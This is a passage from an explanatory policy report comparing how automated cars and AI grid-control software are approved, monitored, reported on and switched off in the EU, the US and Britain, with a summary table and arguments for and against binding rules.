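Such a car has to prompt the driver to take over when it reaches the limits of what it can handle. If the driver does not respond, it normally has to wait at least ten seconds before starting its own emergency stop procedure. At a constant 25 m/s, it would travel 250 metres in that time. It therefore has to detect the end of its permitted conditions well in advance, and handle sudden hazards without the driver.

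Regulation No. 157 also requires an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety. The broader rules that WP.29 has drawn up for automated driving systems combine such an audit with a safety case, tests, and in-service monitoring and reporting. This approach suits learned components better than a fixed list of track tests, which a developer could train the software to pass.

### Vehicle rules in the United States and Britain

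In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no federal authority approves the design before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) acts mostly after vehicles are sold. It requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving and advanced driver assistance, investigates defects and can order a recall.

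California also requires companies to get permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test automated vehicles with a safety driver, to test them without one, and to deploy them. Taxi services also need approval from the state's Public Utilities Commission. The DMV can suspend a permit quickly, as it did with Cruise 22 days after the crash in San Francisco.

The permit gave California leverage that most US grid regulators don't have over a software tool. But the state could use that leverage only after officials knew what had happened. Cruise did not describe the dragging clearly, which shows why reporting duties have to cover the whole event.

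Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, takes responsibility for how the vehicle drives. The person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself, but must respond to a request to take over.

The Act makes it an offence for the company to withhold or falsify certain safety information, and lets the government suspend or withdraw an authorisation. Inspectors can investigate incidents to learn from them without assigning blame. Much of the detail depends on secondary legislation, and the government plans to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

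### Who approves a system and who can switch it off

| | Who approves it | Main evidence | Who reports incidents | Who can stop its use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk grid software in the EU, from December 2027 | Usually the provider itself | Risk management, test results and technical documents | Provider | National market surveillance authority |
| Grid software in the US | Usually the grid company | Compliance with general reliability standards | Grid company, for major disturbances of any cause | No authority dedicated to AI tools |
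| Automated cars in the EU | National approval authority | Tests and a safety audit | Manufacturer | Approval and market surveillance authorities |
| Automated cars in the US | Manufacturer certifies; California also requires permits | Federal standards and permit applications | Manufacturer or operator | NHTSA through a recall; the California DMV through a permit |
| Automated cars in Britain, once the 2024 Act is fully in force | UK government | Evidence that the car can drive safely and legally | Authorised company | UK government |

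A regulator's power to stop a system is more useful for vehicles than for grids. If a regulator suspends a robotaxi fleet, the cars can return to their depots and passengers can travel another way. But an order to disconnect a voltage controller immediately could cause the disturbance it was meant to prevent. Before approving closed-loop grid software, an authority would need to agree on a tested fallback with the transmission system operator, so that the software can be switched off safely if the authority later orders it.

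### Binding rules and the cost of delay

One argument for binding rules is that a grid company's mistake can black out customers of other companies that had no say in the decision. Tong argues that companies are adopting AI faster than anyone can understand and control the risk. Coleman accepts that AI may save customers money but does not want the savings to reduce reliability.

The Florence School of Regulation notes that some critics also consider the EU's definition of a safety component too narrow, because it could exempt software that adjusts customers' electricity demand. Assessing each product separately works badly for such software, because the danger comes from many devices responding at once.

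The argument against binding rules is that they delay useful tools. The European Union acknowledged in its 2026 amendment that late standards and slow preparation by national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Delay also postpones the savings that NESO expects from better switching.

The AI Act would cause little of that delay for load forecasts and other clearly exempt tools. It is more likely to slow borderline products such as switching advisers, whose developers do not yet know which duties will apply. Clearer examples would reduce this delay without weakening the duties. Access to data is another obstacle, and in July 2026 the Commission proposed a voluntary framework for grid companies to share data for developing such tools.

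New York's reports cost utilities much less than an approval process would. They will be most useful to the commission if they list the tools and also cover their performance, including how often recommendations failed a safety check and how often operators overruled them.
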